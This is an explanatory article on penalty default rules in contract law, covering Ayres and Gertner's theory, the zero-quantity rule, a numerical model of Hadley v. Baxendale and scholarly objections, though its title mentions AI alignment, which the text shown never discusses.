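# Penalty Default Rules: Filling Contract Gaps to Force Disclosure, and the Idea's Use in AI Alignment and Transparency

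## Why the law sometimes fills a gap with a term nobody wants

A penalty default rule fills a gap in a contract with a term that at least one of the parties would rather not have. The term is deliberately unwelcome, to give a party who dislikes it a reason to raise the matter during negotiations and reveal information to the other side, or to a later court, that might otherwise have stayed private. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, two American scholars of law and economics, named the idea in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, a 1989 article in the Yale Law Journal.

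### Gaps and the rules that fill them

Every contract has gaps, because nobody can write down what should happen in every possible situation. When a dispute falls into a gap, a court has to choose a rule for filling it. Even refusing to enforce any incomplete contract would be such a rule, as Craswell (1998) points out in *Contract Law*, because it would mean that the parties owe each other nothing.

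Lawyers call these gap-fillers default rules. The parties may replace them with their own terms, which is called contracting around the default, or opting out. An immutable rule applies whatever the parties agree. Ayres and Gertner took their examples of both from the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute that nearly every US state has enacted for sales of goods. A seller can disclaim the Code's implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, so the warranty is a default. The duty to act in good faith is immutable because neither side can disclaim it. Most of contract law beyond its core consists of default rules, and Schwartz and Scott (2016) describe it as a residue that specifies the parts of contracts that parties leave blank.

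Before 1989 most scholars thought a court should fill a gap with the term that the parties "would have wanted" had they thought about it. A default that most parties would have agreed to is called a majoritarian default. The case for it assumes that contracts have gaps because terms cost money to write. Suppose a mishap has a one in a hundred chance of happening, and a clause dealing with it would save the parties $1,000 if it did. The clause is worth $10 on average, so if a lawyer charges $50 to draft it, sensible parties leave it out. Craswell distinguishes two benefits of a good default. When a term costs more to draft than it is worth, the parties will live with whatever the law provides, so the law should provide the efficient term. When drafting is merely a nuisance, a default that matches the parties' wishes saves them the trouble.

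To choose a majoritarian default, a lawmaker has to know what opting out costs the parties as well as how many prefer each term, a point Ayres and Gertner made themselves. Suppose that 80 of 100 pairs of traders prefer term A and 20 prefer term B. If opting out costs every pair the same, A is the cheaper default. But if the 80 are large firms that can opt out for 1 dollar a pair, while the other 20 pairs must spend 10 dollars each, B is cheaper, because opting out costs a total of 80 dollars under B and 200 dollars under A.

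A court can try to avoid the problem by tailoring the default to the two parties before it. This usually means applying a vague standard such as what is "reasonable", and Craswell lists the drawbacks as more litigation, more judicial error and less certainty for the parties about which rule will govern them. Stone, in *Democratic Defaults* (2026), adds that parties often have no selfish reason to give a court the facts it would need to do this.

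### Gaps that somebody prefers

Ayres and Gertner added a second explanation for contract gaps besides drafting costs, which they called strategic incompleteness. A party that knows something the other does not may avoid a subject because raising it would reveal the information, preferring a worse contract at a better price. A gap can therefore remain even when filling it would cost nothing. If drafting costs were the only reason for gaps, a deliberately unattractive default would make little sense, because it would force people to pay for clauses that the law could have supplied free.

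In their example, a sweater is worth $50 to its seller and $150 to a buyer, so a sale creates a gain of $100 for the two to divide. If the seller also takes on an extra duty that costs $10 and adds $50 to the sweater's value for the buyer, the gain rises to $140. Parties who knew everything about each other would include the duty, since both could then be better off.

Now let the seller be unsure how keen the buyer is, and suppose that a silent buyer can get the sweater for 80 dollars. The buyer gains 70 and the seller 30. Asking for the extra duty would mark the buyer as someone with a lot at stake, and the seller might then hold out for 135. The buyer would get something worth 200 for that price, a gain of 65, while the seller would gain 75. The total is larger by 40 dollars, but the buyer is 5 dollars worse off and therefore says nothing. (The two prices are only illustrative; any pair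 that leaves the buyer with less after speaking would do.)

A different default can get this buyer to speak, but cheaper drafting cannot, because drafting costs were not the reason for the silence. If the law filled the gap with a term that left the buyer 20 dollars worse off, silence would yield 50 dollars and speaking 65, so the buyer would speak. The parties would then write the better contract, and the unattractive term would never apply to them. Ayres and Gertner read the English case of Hadley v. Baxendale (1854) as a rule of this kind.

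Some intentional gaps are not strategic in this sense. Negotiators sometimes leave a point open because they tried to agree on it and failed. A penalty meant to force disclosure would reveal nothing in that case, because neither side is hiding anything from the other.

A penalty default is a default term that at least one party does not want, set so that this party has a reason to replace it and thereby reveal information. Craswell and others also call it an information-forcing default. It is easily confused with a penalty clause, which the parties write themselves and which requires whoever breaks the contract to pay a sum meant to punish rather than compensate. American courts refuse to enforce penalty clauses, even freely negotiated ones. French courts enforce them but may reduce an excessive sum, as Calleros (2004) explains in urging American law towards the French position. A penalty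 default comes from the law and applies where the parties wrote nothing. It need not involve a fine or a breach, and the parties can avoid it by agreeing on something else.

Stone objects on moral grounds to using defaults in this way. She thinks a contract deserves respect as the parties' joint attempt to settle what justice between them requires, and that a court filling a gap should offer them a fair baseline for working out their dispute. She rejects gap-filling that aims to give future parties incentives to disclose. Under the economic account, courts do this deliberately, accepting a harsh result for the pair who left the gap in return for better contracts between later parties. Ayres and the law professor Eric Posner also debated, in FSU Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*, whether contract law contains any penalty defaults.

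### The missing price and the missing quantity

Ayres and Gertner's clearest candidate for a penalty default is in the Uniform Commercial Code, which fills in a missing price but not a missing quantity. If the parties meant to be bound but said nothing about price, the New York State Senate's *Section 2-305 Open Price Term* sets "a reasonable price at the time for delivery", which is ordinary majoritarian gap-filling. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-201*, a sale of goods for 500 dollars or more is generally unenforceable without a signed writing, and the writing is never enforceable "beyond the quantity of goods shown". A writing that shows no quantity therefore supports no claim. Ayres and Gertner called this the zero-quantity rule.

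No theory of what the parties would have wanted easily explains why the law sets a missing quantity at zero. Two firms that sign a contract for steel bolts want to trade some bolts. If a court can supply a reasonable price, it could in principle supply a reasonable quantity too.

The law treats a missing price and a missing quantity differently because the quantity would cost a court more to determine. A court can work out a price from dealers' lists or from what similar bolts were selling for that week. The right quantity depends on the parties themselves: how many bolts the buyer's customers will take, how much stock the buyer can store, what other suppliers have promised, and at what volume the seller's machines become expensive to run. An economist would look for the quantity at which one more box is worth to the buyer just what it costs the seller. A judge would have to reconstruct that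 figure years later from the evidence of two parties who both have reason to slant it. The parties knew the number when they signed and could have written it down in seconds. Because taxpayers pay part of the cost of courts, parties also have some incentive to leave expensive questions for a judge, and the threat of non-enforcement removes that incentive.

The Code's drafters gave a different reason for requiring a writing. In their official comment, reprinted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, they present it as a guard against invented contracts, and they allow the price to be omitted because price lists and current market prices already make perjury difficult. Ayres and Gertner's account is thus an economic rationale for the rule, not a report of what the drafters had in mind. It fits some of the exceptions rather well, because in those cases the court already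 has a quantity and doesn't have to construct one. A contract without the required writing is still enforceable for goods that the buyer has received and accepted, and up to whatever quantity the defendant admits in court.

A rival reading, which fits only some cases, is that a missing quantity shows the parties never made a deal. According to the official comment to another section, which the D.C. Council publishes, the more terms parties leave open, the less likely it is that they intended to be bound. If this reading fit every case, refusing enforcement would be majoritarian. But section 2-201 applies even when other evidence of a deal is strong.

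The rule still decides large disputes. *The Evolving Standards of Requirements Contracts in Michigan After Airboss* (August and White, 2025) traces the effects of a 2023 ruling in a dispute between two car-parts suppliers. MSSC bought parts from Airboss under a "blanket" purchase order that bound Airboss for the lifetime of a vehicle program, while MSSC's annual volumes were estimates, not guarantees. Airboss threatened to stop deliveries unless it got a higher price, according to Justia's *MSSC, Inc v. Airboss Flexible Products Co*, and MSSC sued. A Michigan appeals court had held in 1986 that "blanket order" was a quantity term, if an imprecise one. The state's supreme court overruled that decision. It held that the word stated no quantity, so Airboss was bound only by the separate orders it accepted.

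MSSC could have avoided this result without a forecast. The Code lets parties measure quantity by the buyer's requirements or the seller's output if the contract says so, and August and White describe an earlier Michigan case in which "all wood sawable" was enough. Once a writing contains such a term, a court will hear outside evidence about what it covers. The harsh default is easier to defend because adding the word "all" can be enough to opt out. The buyer does have to give up the freedom to commit the seller without committing itself.

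### Who should bear the penalty

The zero-quantity rule is meant to get information to courts. Both firms know, or can easily settle, how many bolts they are trading, but a judge does not. Ayres and Gertner favour non-enforcement for this purpose. Both sides lose the benefit of the bargain, so each has a reason to state the quantity, and neither gets a windfall from omitting it. If the buyer could instead demand any quantity it liked, buyers would have a reason to leave the quantity out.

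Non-enforcement treats the parties most evenly on the day they sign. By the time of a lawsuit, the market has usually moved and one party wants out of the contract. In the Michigan case, that party was the supplier, Airboss. Non-enforcement gave Airboss the exit it wanted, although MSSC's own order form had left the quantity open. Both parties still have a reason to be precise beforehand, since neither can be sure which way prices will go and either could lose if the contract isn't enforced.

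When the purpose is to inform the other party, Ayres and Gertner would set the default against whichever side knows more, rather than penalize both. In their example, a buyer pays a deposit on a house, then backs out and forfeits the money. The seller and the estate broker both want the deposit, but their agreement does not mention it. The broker has seen this happen many times, while the seller may never have thought of it. If the law gave the broker a share by default, the broker could keep quiet and collect. Ayres and Gertner would instead give the whole deposit to the seller. A broker who wants part of it then has to put a clause in the agreement, so the seller learns of the question in time to bargain over it. The argument holds even if most sellers, once told, would agree to an equal split.

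Craswell applies the same logic to a buyer who wrongly believes that the law makes a seller who breaks the contract pay heavy damages. The legal default is actually a small sum, and the seller knows this. The buyer therefore takes out too little insurance and sees no reason to ask for a better remedy. If the default were heavy damages, a seller who wanted a lower figure would have to write it into the contract, and the buyer would learn the truth by reading it. Craswell also notes that the parties may forget to opt out and be left with a term chosen to suit neither of them, and that it is not always clear which side is better informed.

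The wrong penalty can reward the vagueness that the law should discourage. Ayres and Gertner illustrate this with Lefkowitz v. Great Minneapolis Surplus Store, a 1957 Minnesota case. *Advertisements as Offers* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) reprints the opinion. In April 1956 the store advertised three fur coats "Worth to $100.00" for a dollar each, first come, first served. A week later it advertised a black lapin (rabbit fur) stole "worth $139.50", also for a dollar. Lefkowitz was first at the counter both times, but the store turned him away each time, citing a "house rule" that the offers were for women only, which neither advertisement had mentioned.

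The court held that the advertisement for the stole was a binding offer and awarded Lefkowitz 138.50 dollars, the stole's stated value minus its price. He got nothing for the coats because "worth to" 100 dollars might mean much less, and the trial court had found their value too "speculative and uncertain" to support damages.

So the store had to pay for the advertisement that gave an exact value but not for the one that was vague, though both could attract customers. Refusing a remedy for the vague one hurt only the shopper. The store lost nothing, even though it had chosen the words and was far better placed than any shopper to know what the coats were worth. An advertiser who read the decision would learn to write "worth to". If the court had instead set the default against the store, it would have valued each coat at the full 100 dollars and awarded damages of 99. A store whose coats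 were really worth 60 dollars would then have had good reason to print that figure.

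## How the rule draws out information: the miller and the carrier

Ayres and Gertner's main example of a default set against the better-informed party is the damages rule from *Hadley v. Baxendale*, which the English Court of Exchequer decided in 1854. Joseph and Jonah Hadley ran a steam-powered flour mill in Gloucester. In May 1853 the engine's crankshaft broke and the mill stopped. The engine's makers, in Greenwich, needed the broken shaft as a pattern for a new one, so the Hadleys paid the carriers Pickford & Co. 2 pounds 4 shillings to take it there. Pickford's clerk had said it would arrive the day after it was sent. Pickford's neglect delayed the shaft, and the mill stood idle five days longer than it otherwise would have.

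The Hadleys sued Pickford and its managing director, Joseph Baxendale, for 300 pounds. Pickford paid 25 pounds into court to settle the claim, and a jury awarded 25 more. Pickford then asked for a new trial, arguing that lost profits were too remote a consequence of a late parcel. Its lawyers told the Court of Exchequer that carriers would need "a spirit of prophecy" if they had to answer for losses like these.

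The court granted the new trial and laid down a two-part rule. A party that breaks a contract must pay for losses that follow in the usual course of things. It must also pay for losses that both parties, when they made the contract, could reasonably have had in mind as the probable result of a breach. It therefore owes damages for losses due to special circumstances only if it knew of those circumstances. Baron Alderson, who delivered the judgment, thought that most millers who send off a broken shaft would lose no profits through a delay, since a miller might have a spare shaft or the mill might be out of order in some other way. If Pickford had known that this mill depended on this shaft, Alderson added, the parties "might have specially provided for the breach of contract by special terms".

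That remark comes close to the economic reading of the case, in which the rule gives a customer with an unusual amount at stake a reason to say so before the contract is made. Faust's history of the case, *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1994), traces the rule back to the French jurist Pothier, who reasoned that people who break a promise without fraud have agreed to be liable only for losses they could have contemplated.

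The Hadleys may have warned Pickford. According to the law report, their servant told Pickford's clerk that the mill was stopped and that the shaft had to be sent immediately. Alderson said that the clerk had heard only that the article was a broken mill shaft and that the customers were the millers. Faust thinks the evidence favours the servant. The accounts are consistent if the servant gave the warning on 13 May, when he asked about delivery times, and nobody repeated it when Pickford took the shaft on 14 May. Faust doubts that the judges had this in mind. If the clerk did know, the Hadleys gave the information and lost anyway, which makes their case a poor illustration of the rule it established. Pickford's lawyers also argued that notice to a clerk could not increase a carrier's liability without a special contract. If they were right, opting out of the rule takes more effort than telling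 a clerk.

### A model with two kinds of miller

Well before 1989, economists had explained the Hadley rule as a way of drawing out information. Posner (1997), in *Contract Remedies*, traces the argument to a 1972 article. Some early discussions covered only customers with a lot to lose. Ayres and Gertner's model also includes customers with little to lose, who have their own reasons for speaking or keeping quiet.

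The model has two kinds of miller: low-loss millers, who would lose a modest sum if a shipment went wrong, and high-loss millers, who would lose a large one. Each miller knows which kind he is, but the carrier knows only how common each kind is and has to decide in advance how much care to take. Carriers compete, so the price of a shipment equals their average cost, including the damages they expect to pay. Everybody cares only about average costs, so nobody will pay extra to avoid risk.

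The law can choose between two defaults. Under the Hadley rule, a carrier who hasn't been told of special circumstances pays only the ordinary loss, which here is that of a low-loss miller. Under full liability, the carrier pays whatever the miller actually lost.

A version with two levels of precaution keeps the algebra short. Let s be the basic cost of shipping. Low precaution costs the carrier k and leaves a chance r of a loss, while high precaution costs K and leaves a smaller chance R. The loss is d for a low-loss miller and D for a high-loss miller. If low precaution suits the first and high precaution suits the second, competing carriers who can tell them apart will charge:

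- low-loss price = s + k + r × d
- high-loss price = s + K + R × D

When a carrier takes low precaution with a high-loss shipment, the expected cost of the shipment rises by an amount f:

- f = (k + r × D) − (K + R × D)

The last symbol, c, is the cost of contracting around the default. It covers the time and effort of explaining one's position and agreeing on a special term, and it may differ between the two kinds of miller.

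Under the Hadley rule, a high-loss miller who stays silent pays the low-loss price and bears the uncompensated part of the loss, r × (D − d), for a total of s + k + r × D. If he speaks, he pays the high-loss price plus c. Speaking is cheaper when f exceeds c. He gains only because the carrier takes better care of the shaft, since the carrier raises the price to cover the larger compensation.

### The example in numbers

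Suppose, purely as an illustration, that shipping costs 10 dollars. Low precaution costs 1 dollar and leaves a 10% chance of a loss, and high precaution costs 6 dollars and leaves a 2% chance. Low-loss millers stand to lose 50 dollars and high-loss millers 500. Two millers in every hundred are of the high-loss kind. The expected cost of a shipment, counting shipping, precaution and loss, is then:

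| | Low precaution | High precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Low-loss miller | 10 + 1 + 5 = 16 | 10 + 6 + 1 = 17 |
| High-loss miller | 10 + 1 + 50 = 61 | 10 + 6 + 10 = 26 |

Carriers who knew each miller's type would charge low-loss millers 16 dollars for low precaution and high-loss millers 26 dollars for high precaution. Giving a high-loss miller low precaution wastes 61 minus 26 dollars, so f is 35.

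Suppose opting out costs a high-loss miller 5 dollars and a low-loss miller 3. If a high-loss miller says nothing under the Hadley rule, he pays 16 dollars for the shipment, and the carrier owes him only 50 of the 500 he may lose. With a 10% chance of loss, the other 450 costs him 45 on average, for a total of 61. If he speaks up, he pays 26 for the shipment and 5 for the special term, a total of 31. So he speaks up, and the carrier can infer that millers who say nothing are low-loss. Economists call this a separating outcome because the two kinds of miller reveal themselves and get different terms.

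Under full liability the carrier owes each miller his whole loss, which averages 59 dollars across all millers. With low precaution the price is 10 + 1 + 5.90, or 16.90 dollars. High precaution for everybody would raise it to 17.18, so carriers choose low precaution for every shipment. A high-loss miller will get his 500 dollars back if the shaft goes astray, so he does not care how carefully the carrier handles it, and disclosing his high loss would raise his price from 16.90 to 26. Each low-loss miller pays 90 cents towards the losses of others, but disclosing his low loss would cost him 3 dollars. Everyone therefore stays silent and gets the same terms, which is called a pooling outcome.

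In every 1,000 shipments, 20 belong to high-loss millers. Under the Hadley rule, those millers spend 5 dollars per shipment to opt out, which wastes 100 dollars in total. Under full liability, carriers mishandle the same 20 shipments, which wastes 35 dollars per shipment, or 700 dollars in total.

Pooling has a further cost that these totals leave out, because they hold the number of shipments fixed. A low-loss miller for whom carriage is worth 16.50 will not ship at 16.90, although the service costs only 16 to provide. High-loss millers ship too much, because others pay part of their costs. Posner counts both effects, along with the wrong level of care, as the inefficiencies the Hadley rule is supposed to cure.

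One drawback of the Hadley rule is that the carrier is tempted to break the contract on purpose when a high-loss miller has not disclosed its potential loss. Suppose another customer offers the carrier 100 dollars for the space on the wagon. A carrier that owes the miller at most 50 dollars will take the offer, even if it has guessed that the miller will lose 500. If the carrier were liable for the full 500, it would refuse.

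### When the answer changes

The Hadley rule does better in this example partly because low-loss millers find it too expensive to opt out of full liability. If opting out costs them 50 cents instead of 3 dollars, all 980 will opt out to save 90 cents each. The carrier then knows that the remaining 20 are high-loss millers, charges them 26 dollars and takes high precaution. Full liability therefore also separates the two kinds of miller, at a total cost of 490 dollars. That is less than the 700 lost through pooling but more than the 100 spent under the Hadley rule, because many more millers have to speak up.

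Now suppose opting out costs the low-loss millers 80 cents each. They will still do it, since each saves 90 cents, but together they spend 784 dollars to prevent a waste of 700 dollars. Most of what each miller saves is a cost shifted to someone else. Craswell warns in general terms that customers may spend too much on setting themselves apart, because a better price for them need not be a gain for everyone together.

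The Hadley rule can fail when opting out costs high-loss millers too much. If speaking costs a high-loss miller 40 dollars, he would rather accept the 35-dollar loss from poor handling. The rule then draws out no information, and the waste is 700 dollars under either default. The only difference is that the high-loss millers bear the loss themselves under the Hadley rule and share it with everyone else under full liability. A default that left a silent miller more than 40 dollars worse off might still make them speak, but each would then spend 40 dollars to avoid a 35-dollar loss.

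The analysis so far assumes that high-loss millers are rare. Posner thinks the case for the Hadley rule depends on this assumption, and he sees no reason to believe it. He suggests that the values customers place on delivery are roughly normally distributed, so a model with two kinds of customer should make them equally common. If half the millers are high-loss, those 500 would each spend 5 dollars to opt out of the Hadley rule, or 2,500 dollars in all. Under full liability, the common price would rise to 21.50 dollars and the 500 low-loss millers would opt out at 3 dollars each, or 1,500 dollars in all, making full liability the cheaper rule. If opting out cost both kinds 5 dollars, the two rules would cost the same.

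Posner is right that the result depends on the proportions, but the even split is a guess. Late parcels could just as well cause many small losses and a few very large ones. Baron Alderson evidently thought so when he said that the "great multitude" of millers would lose no profits, though he had no figures either.

Even when high-loss millers are a minority, the Hadley rule can lead to too much disclosure. Posner credits this point to Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell, two other economic analysts of law. Suppose one miller in ten is high-loss. Under full liability, carriers would now find it worthwhile to take high precaution with every shipment. The high-loss millers would get the care they need, and the only waste would be 1 dollar of unnecessary care for each of the 900 others. Under the Hadley rule, carriers would take low precaution with anyone who said nothing, so high-loss millers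 would disclose whenever it cost them less than 35 dollars. If it cost 20 dollars each, the 100 high-loss millers would spend 2,000 dollars, more than twice the waste under full liability. They would disclose because silence gets them low precaution under the Hadley rule, even though full liability would give them high precaution without any disclosure.

### Choosing a default when information matters

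A lawmaker therefore has to consider who will disclose information under each default and how the other side will act on what it learns, as well as how many parties prefer each default and what opting out costs. A default that a minority dislikes may be best if that minority has valuable information and can disclose it easily, but the default may have to work against the majority if the majority can disclose more easily.

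The best default can even be one that nobody wants, as with the zero-quantity rule. Parties who like a default can say nothing, so getting everyone to speak requires a default that all of them dislike. This is worthwhile only if opting out costs little and the information is valuable for nearly every contract.

Ayres and Gertner's model also gives a reason to be wary of tailored defaults, such as full liability. A court that tailors the terms perfectly afterwards can remove the reason to disclose information beforehand. By the time of a lawsuit, the judge can hear evidence about the mill, establish that the miller lost exactly 500 dollars and award that sum. But the carrier needed to know about the 500 dollars when it was deciding how to handle the shaft, and a miller who can count on an accurate award later has no reason to tell the carrier then. In the main example, this lack of disclosure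 costs 700 dollars per 1,000 shipments, even if the judge never makes a mistake and the trial is free.

The objection to tailoring weakens if the carrier could not have used the information anyway. Suppose every parcel travels on the same wagon and the carrier has no practical way to give one of them special care. A high-loss miller who speaks would pay 61 dollars for full cover plus the cost of speaking, whereas staying silent under the Hadley rule would cost him only 61 dollars. Craswell notes that in mass businesses that cannot adjust their conduct or prices for individual customers, removing the difference in information brings no efficiency gain.

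### Limits that Ayres and Gertner accepted

Carriers may sort their customers without relying on a default. They can offer a menu of ordinary handling with 50 dollars of cover for 16 dollars, or careful handling with 500 dollars of cover for 26 dollars. Each miller then picks the package that suits him, and his choice reveals which kind of customer he is. Similarly, according to Posner, real carriers often limit their liability and sell separate insurance for expensive goods. If offering such a menu costs little, the law's choice of default matters much less.

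A menu is less benign when the carrier has no competitors, because the carrier then wants to charge high-loss millers as much as it can and has to stop them from buying the cheap package. Posner explains that it does this by setting the damages in that package below even a low-loss miller's loss. Since the carrier then owes so little, it takes too little care with those shipments, and this can happen under either default. Market power also weakens the incentive to speak under the Hadley rule. If silence costs a high-loss miller 61 dollars and speaking costs 5, he will speak only if he expects the carrier to charge less than 56 dollars for the better service, which he could count on getting for 26 under competition.

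A penalty may also be too small to make a party reveal a valuable secret. Ayres and Gertner discuss a case from the law professor Victor Goldberg, in which a customer agrees to buy something from a shop and then backs out. The shop's lost profit is its markup, the difference between what it paid for the goods and what it charges. Denying shops this profit by default would give them a reason to write the sum into their contracts, but many would rather lose the profit on an occasional sale than tell every customer the markup. If one customer in fifty backs out and the markup is 100 dollars, the default costs the shop an average of 2 dollars per sale. If customers who knew the markup would bargain the price down by 5 dollars, the shop will not disclose it.

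A harsher default might be easier to justify for the shop than for the miller. The miller must use up 40 dollars' worth of time and effort to speak, while most of the 5 dollars the shop loses by disclosing its markup goes to its customers.

Finally, people who have to share what they know may stop trying to find things out. The miller in the model knows his own losses without effort, so a rule that makes him reveal them does not make him less informed. But a mining company might spend 100,000 dollars surveying a field and find ore. If the law made it tell the owner before buying, the owner would raise the price, perhaps by so much that the company could not recover the cost of the survey. Companies that foresaw this would not survey, and there would be nothing to disclose. Ayres and Gertner accepted that forced disclosure can weaken the incentive to acquire information, so a penalty default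 is safest where the information is a by-product of running a business.

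## Objections: whether penalty defaults work, and whether they exist

In the Hadley model, a miller benefits from disclosing a large potential loss because competition among carriers gets him careful handling at cost. Johnston objected in *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (1990) that this leaves out bargaining. A buyer who is haggling usually tries to persuade the seller that the deal isn't worth much to him, but a miller who announces that his whole business depends on one shaft reveals that the deal is worth a lot to him.

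Suppose a carrier with no competitors cannot tell its customers apart, so it charges them all 60 dollars for carriage with limited liability for losses. A customer who values that contract at 100 dollars gains 40 dollars. If he reveals how much full liability would be worth to him, the carrier can offer it at a price that takes his whole gain, so he does better to stay silent and bear the uninsured risk. A customer who values carriage at only 40 dollars loses nothing by speaking, because he would not ship at 60 dollars anyway, and the carrier would rather sell him a cheaper contract with less liability than lose him. Johnston thinks generous liability is often the better default because the customers who want to opt out of it are the ones who gain by revealing what they want.

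The carrier also has private information about how often it fails to deliver. A customer will pay for extra cover only if he thinks failure is fairly likely, so to sell it, the carrier would have to undermine the claim of reliability that won his business.

Ayres and Gertner later studied market power themselves and concluded that lawmakers might have little hope of finding the efficient rule in practice, as Adler (1999) reports in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*.

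Johnston also reviewed hundreds of cases on consequential damages from the previous 120 years and found very few in which the injured party even claimed to have warned the other side that its loss could be unusually large. Johnston calls the survey informal, and it is weak evidence. Courts now make a party pay for any loss it had reason to foresee, so fewer customers need to give a warning. And a customer who gave one, and got careful service or a clear clause in return, would seldom end up in court.

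### Silence when losses are uncertain

Adler's objection applies even when carriers compete. In the standard model, a high-loss miller is certain to lose a large sum if the shaft goes astray. In reality he may lose nothing, for instance if a mechanic gets the mill running in the meantime. So customers differ in how likely they are to suffer a loss and in how large it would be.

In Adler's example, a failed delivery gives a low-value shipper a 60% chance of losing 100 dollars and a high-value shipper a 90% chance of losing 200. The default caps damages at 100 dollars, which leaves the high-value shipper undercompensated, as a penalty default should. But he is also more likely than a low-value shipper to claim the first 100 dollars, and the carrier cannot charge him for that added risk until it knows he is a high-value shipper.

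A few more figures, which are not Adler's, show how this can keep him silent. Suppose deliveries fail 10% of the time with low precaution and 2% of the time with high precaution, which costs 12 dollars more. Nearly all shippers are low-value. Leaving out costs that are the same either way, the high-value shipper faces:

- silence: 6 dollars in the price for the damages an average shipper collects, plus 9 dollars of uncompensated loss, or 15 dollars in all
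- speaking: 12 dollars for high precaution plus 3.60 for full cover, or 15.60 in all

The shipper stays silent even if speaking takes no effort. Yet high precaution would be worthwhile, because with low precaution his shipment costs 18 dollars, 3 of which the other shippers pay.

Both kinds of shipper then pool on the penalty default. They pay the same price, the high-value shippers bear the penalty, and the carrier does not learn which shippers are which. Adler points out that this can be worse than pooling under full liability, because a carrier whose liability is capped ignores losses above the cap when deciding how careful to be with everyone's goods.

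Sometimes only some of the high-value shippers leave the pool. Suppose 40 shippers in 100 are high-value and the other 60 always stay silent. The average claim is now larger, so silence costs a high-value shipper 16.20 dollars, while speaking costs 15.60, and some of them speak. Each one who speaks lowers the cost of silence for the rest, until 25 have spoken and silence also costs 15.60 dollars. The model doesn't determine which 25 speak, because high-value shippers are all alike and, at that point, indifferent between speaking and silence. Adler warns that small influences outside the model could then lead many more or many fewer to speak, and carriers would set the wrong prices.

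A different penalty could restore the incentive to disclose. Adler considers a default that pays every victim of a breach a fixed sum equal to a low-value shipper's average loss, which is 60 dollars in this example. A higher chance of loss no longer brings a larger payment, so staying silent would cost the high-value shipper 18 dollars, and he speaks up. But a shipper who lost nothing might invent a breach to collect the 60 dollars, and a court would have to work out the average loss for each class of customer.

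Ayres and Gertner replied the same year, as did Bebchuk and Shavell, whose *Reconsidering Contractual Liability and the Incentive to Reveal Information* (1999) called Adler's model a natural extension of their own. According to Adler's *Hadley reprise*, both pairs accepted that parties can pool on a penalty default but stressed that pooling is not inevitable and may not be common. Adler agreed, and claimed only that penalty defaults are efficient in fewer circumstances than people had thought.

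### An attempt to measure

How much narrower depends on facts about real customers. Posner doubted that anyone could measure how much buyers value performance, let alone combine that measurement with everything else in the model. Ayres answered that scholars had been open about the difficulty. His own work with Gertner had shown that the best rule can depend on small differences in what it costs the parties to contract.

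*Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale* (Geis, 2005) tried to measure the Hadley rule's effects. A hypothetical example in the article compares the rule with full liability for 100 buyers, 65 of whom place a high value on performance. If losses are certain, these 65 disclose this under the Hadley rule, and the total benefit to buyers is $19,375, against $18,050 under full liability. If losses are uncertain, a high-value buyer would still gain $15.50 from better precautions, but disclosure costs $10 in effort and $7.88 in a higher price. All buyers stay silent under either rule, and both rules yield $16,618.

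Geis took real valuations from the work of two marketing researchers, Klaus Wertenbroch and Bernd Skiera, who had measured what people would pay for three cheap products: an ergonomic pen, a slice of pound cake and a can of Coca-Cola. Each participant named a price, and the researchers then drew another at random. If the random price was no higher than the participant's own, the participant had to buy at the random price. Participants therefore did best by naming the most they would pay, since a higher figure could make them overpay and a lower one could make them miss a purchase worth making.

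Geis fitted distributions to these data, drew 100 simulated buyers at a time, and gave each a random chance of suffering consequential losses. Sellers could take low, medium or high precautions. Over many repetitions, the Hadley rule typically did better than full liability in all three markets.

But full liability did better when high-value buyers were much more likely to suffer consequential losses, which is the situation Adler describes. It also did better when low-value buyers got most of the benefit from disclosure, or when opting out cost high-value buyers much more than low-value ones. Geis assumed perfect competition, so the study does not rebut Johnston's objection. It is also weak evidence about commercial losses, because the price a student will pay for a Coke is a poor guide to a factory's losses when a part arrives late.

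### Whether contract law contains any

Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, made the more basic objection that penalty defaults are "a theoretical curiosity" and do not exist in legal doctrine. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, reported this argument and found about twenty earlier articles that took penalty defaults as a central topic.

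The Hadley rule's status as a penalty default is the easiest to dispute. If most millers have little to lose, limited liability is the rule most of them would choose. Ayres and Gertner had said in 1989 that the case could be described this way. Robert Scott added that most contracting parties would favour a rule that stops a minority from hiding information at their expense. Boardman reports that Ayres accepted Scott's point and conceded that Hadley was not the cleanest example.

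But Ayres also saw that if people choose a rule before they know which side of a contract they will be on, they will favour any disclosure rule that improves contracts overall. Every successful penalty default then counts as majoritarian, which makes Posner's claim true by definition. Ayres more usefully asks whether the best defence of a rule is its effect on information, whatever the judges who made it intended. The zero-quantity rule passes that test more easily than Hadley, since few parties who sign a contract intend to trade nothing.

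In *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, the economist Eric Maskin asked whether theory gives any reason to want such rules, leaving aside whether the law contains them. Ayres read Maskin as denying that penalty defaults are efficient, and replied to both critics in *Ya-Huh* (2006), arguing that penalty defaults exist and that the law should have them.

Adler had already looked for a rule other than Hadley that sorts parties by type, and found no fully worked example. So Adler built one from a 1987 case in which Volkswagen ended its contract with a dealer, Empire, that also sold Fords. The contract did not say whether Empire could sell other makes, and the court sided with Volkswagen. A default against selling other makes might lead financially weak dealers to identify themselves, because they most need a second brand to survive a bad year. But a dealer who asks to sell other makes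 reveals itself as a poor credit risk, and the manufacturer will charge more to finance it, so a weak dealer may prefer to keep quiet. Adler thought the example probably fanciful, and took the lack of better ones as a sign that the Hadley model does not extend very far.

### Reading insurance policies against the insurer

Boardman thinks there is at least one real penalty default, the doctrine of contra proferentem, under which a court reads an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. Courts apply it most often to insurance policies, where it usually means the insurer has to pay. In a 1982 Texas case, water from an underground main had damaged property, and the policy excluded damage by "water below the surface of the ground". The court found it unclear whether the exclusion covered water from an artificial source and held the insurer liable. It reasoned that if the insurer had meant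 all underground water, it would have written that.

Posner regards the doctrine as a presumption about how to read words, which would mean it fills no gap. Boardman replies that an ambiguous clause gives a court two sets of instructions, which is as much a gap as having none. She also cites the contracts scholar Arthur Corbin, who argued that the doctrine is not really one of interpretation, because it does not help a court find out what anybody meant.

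A further objection is that insurers cannot opt out of the doctrine itself. No court would honour a clause telling it to read ambiguities in the insurer's favour. Boardman answers that insurers can still avoid each result by writing a clearer exclusion, so the individual terms the doctrine produces are defaults. They are penalties because the court picks the reading the insurer opposes instead of asking what the parties would have agreed on, partly in the hope that the next clause will be better drafted.

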